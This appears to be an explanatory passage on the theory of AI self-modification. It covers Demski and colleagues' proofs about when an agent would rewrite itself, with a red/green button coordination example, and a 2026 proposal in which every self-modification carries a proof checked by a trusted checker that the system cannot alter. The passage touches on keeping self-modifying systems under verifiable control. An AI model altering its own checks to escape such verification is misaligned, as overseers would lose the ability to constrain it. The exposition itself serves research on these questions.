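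In the easiest case, an agent chooses a complete plan in advance, covering every situation it might meet, and its rewards depend only on how it behaves. A proof of a few lines shows that such an agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. For any plan that involves rewriting, another plan produces the same behaviour without it, so the two score equally. Demski and colleagues called this result "not very satisfying", because an agent that has decided everything in advance never has to trust a later decision.

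A more realistic agent makes each choice as it comes, so it can fail to coordinate with itself. Suppose someone asks it twice to press a red or a green button, wiping its memory of the first choice in between. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times and nothing for a mixture. If it assigns probability *q* to its other choice being green, pressing green is worth 10*q* dollars and pressing red is worth 5(1 − *q*). Whenever *q* is below one-third it presses red, although pressing green twice would pay more. Such an agent would have a reason to change itself. To prove that an agent of this type would not choose to do so, Demski and colleagues had to assume that problems like this never arise, and they acknowledged that the proof relied too heavily on that assumption.

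Demski and colleagues described their results as preliminary sketches and wrote that theorems of this kind "have a long way to go" before they could provide significant practical guidance. Twelve years after MIRI's workshop on the Löbian obstacle, theorists had a more promising setting for the problem but still no method developers could use.

The idea of an AI that must prove its changes safe has also reappeared in programming language research, a field with few ties to MIRI. Some programs can inspect and modify themselves while they run, which makes it very hard to establish in advance what they will do. In *A Rational Defense of Reasonable Reflection* (2026), Amin proposed that every modification carry a proof, so that people could still prove things about the whole system. She argued that progress in software verification and large language models was a reason to revisit the subject.

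Her proposal is narrower than MIRI's. If people trust the program that checks the proofs, and the system cannot alter that program, the system never has to prove that its own logic is sound, so the Löbian obstacle does not arise. The checker can enforce only properties that someone has stated precisely, such as a limit on which files a program may change. Nobody has yet written down "does what its users intend" in a form that a proof checker could use.
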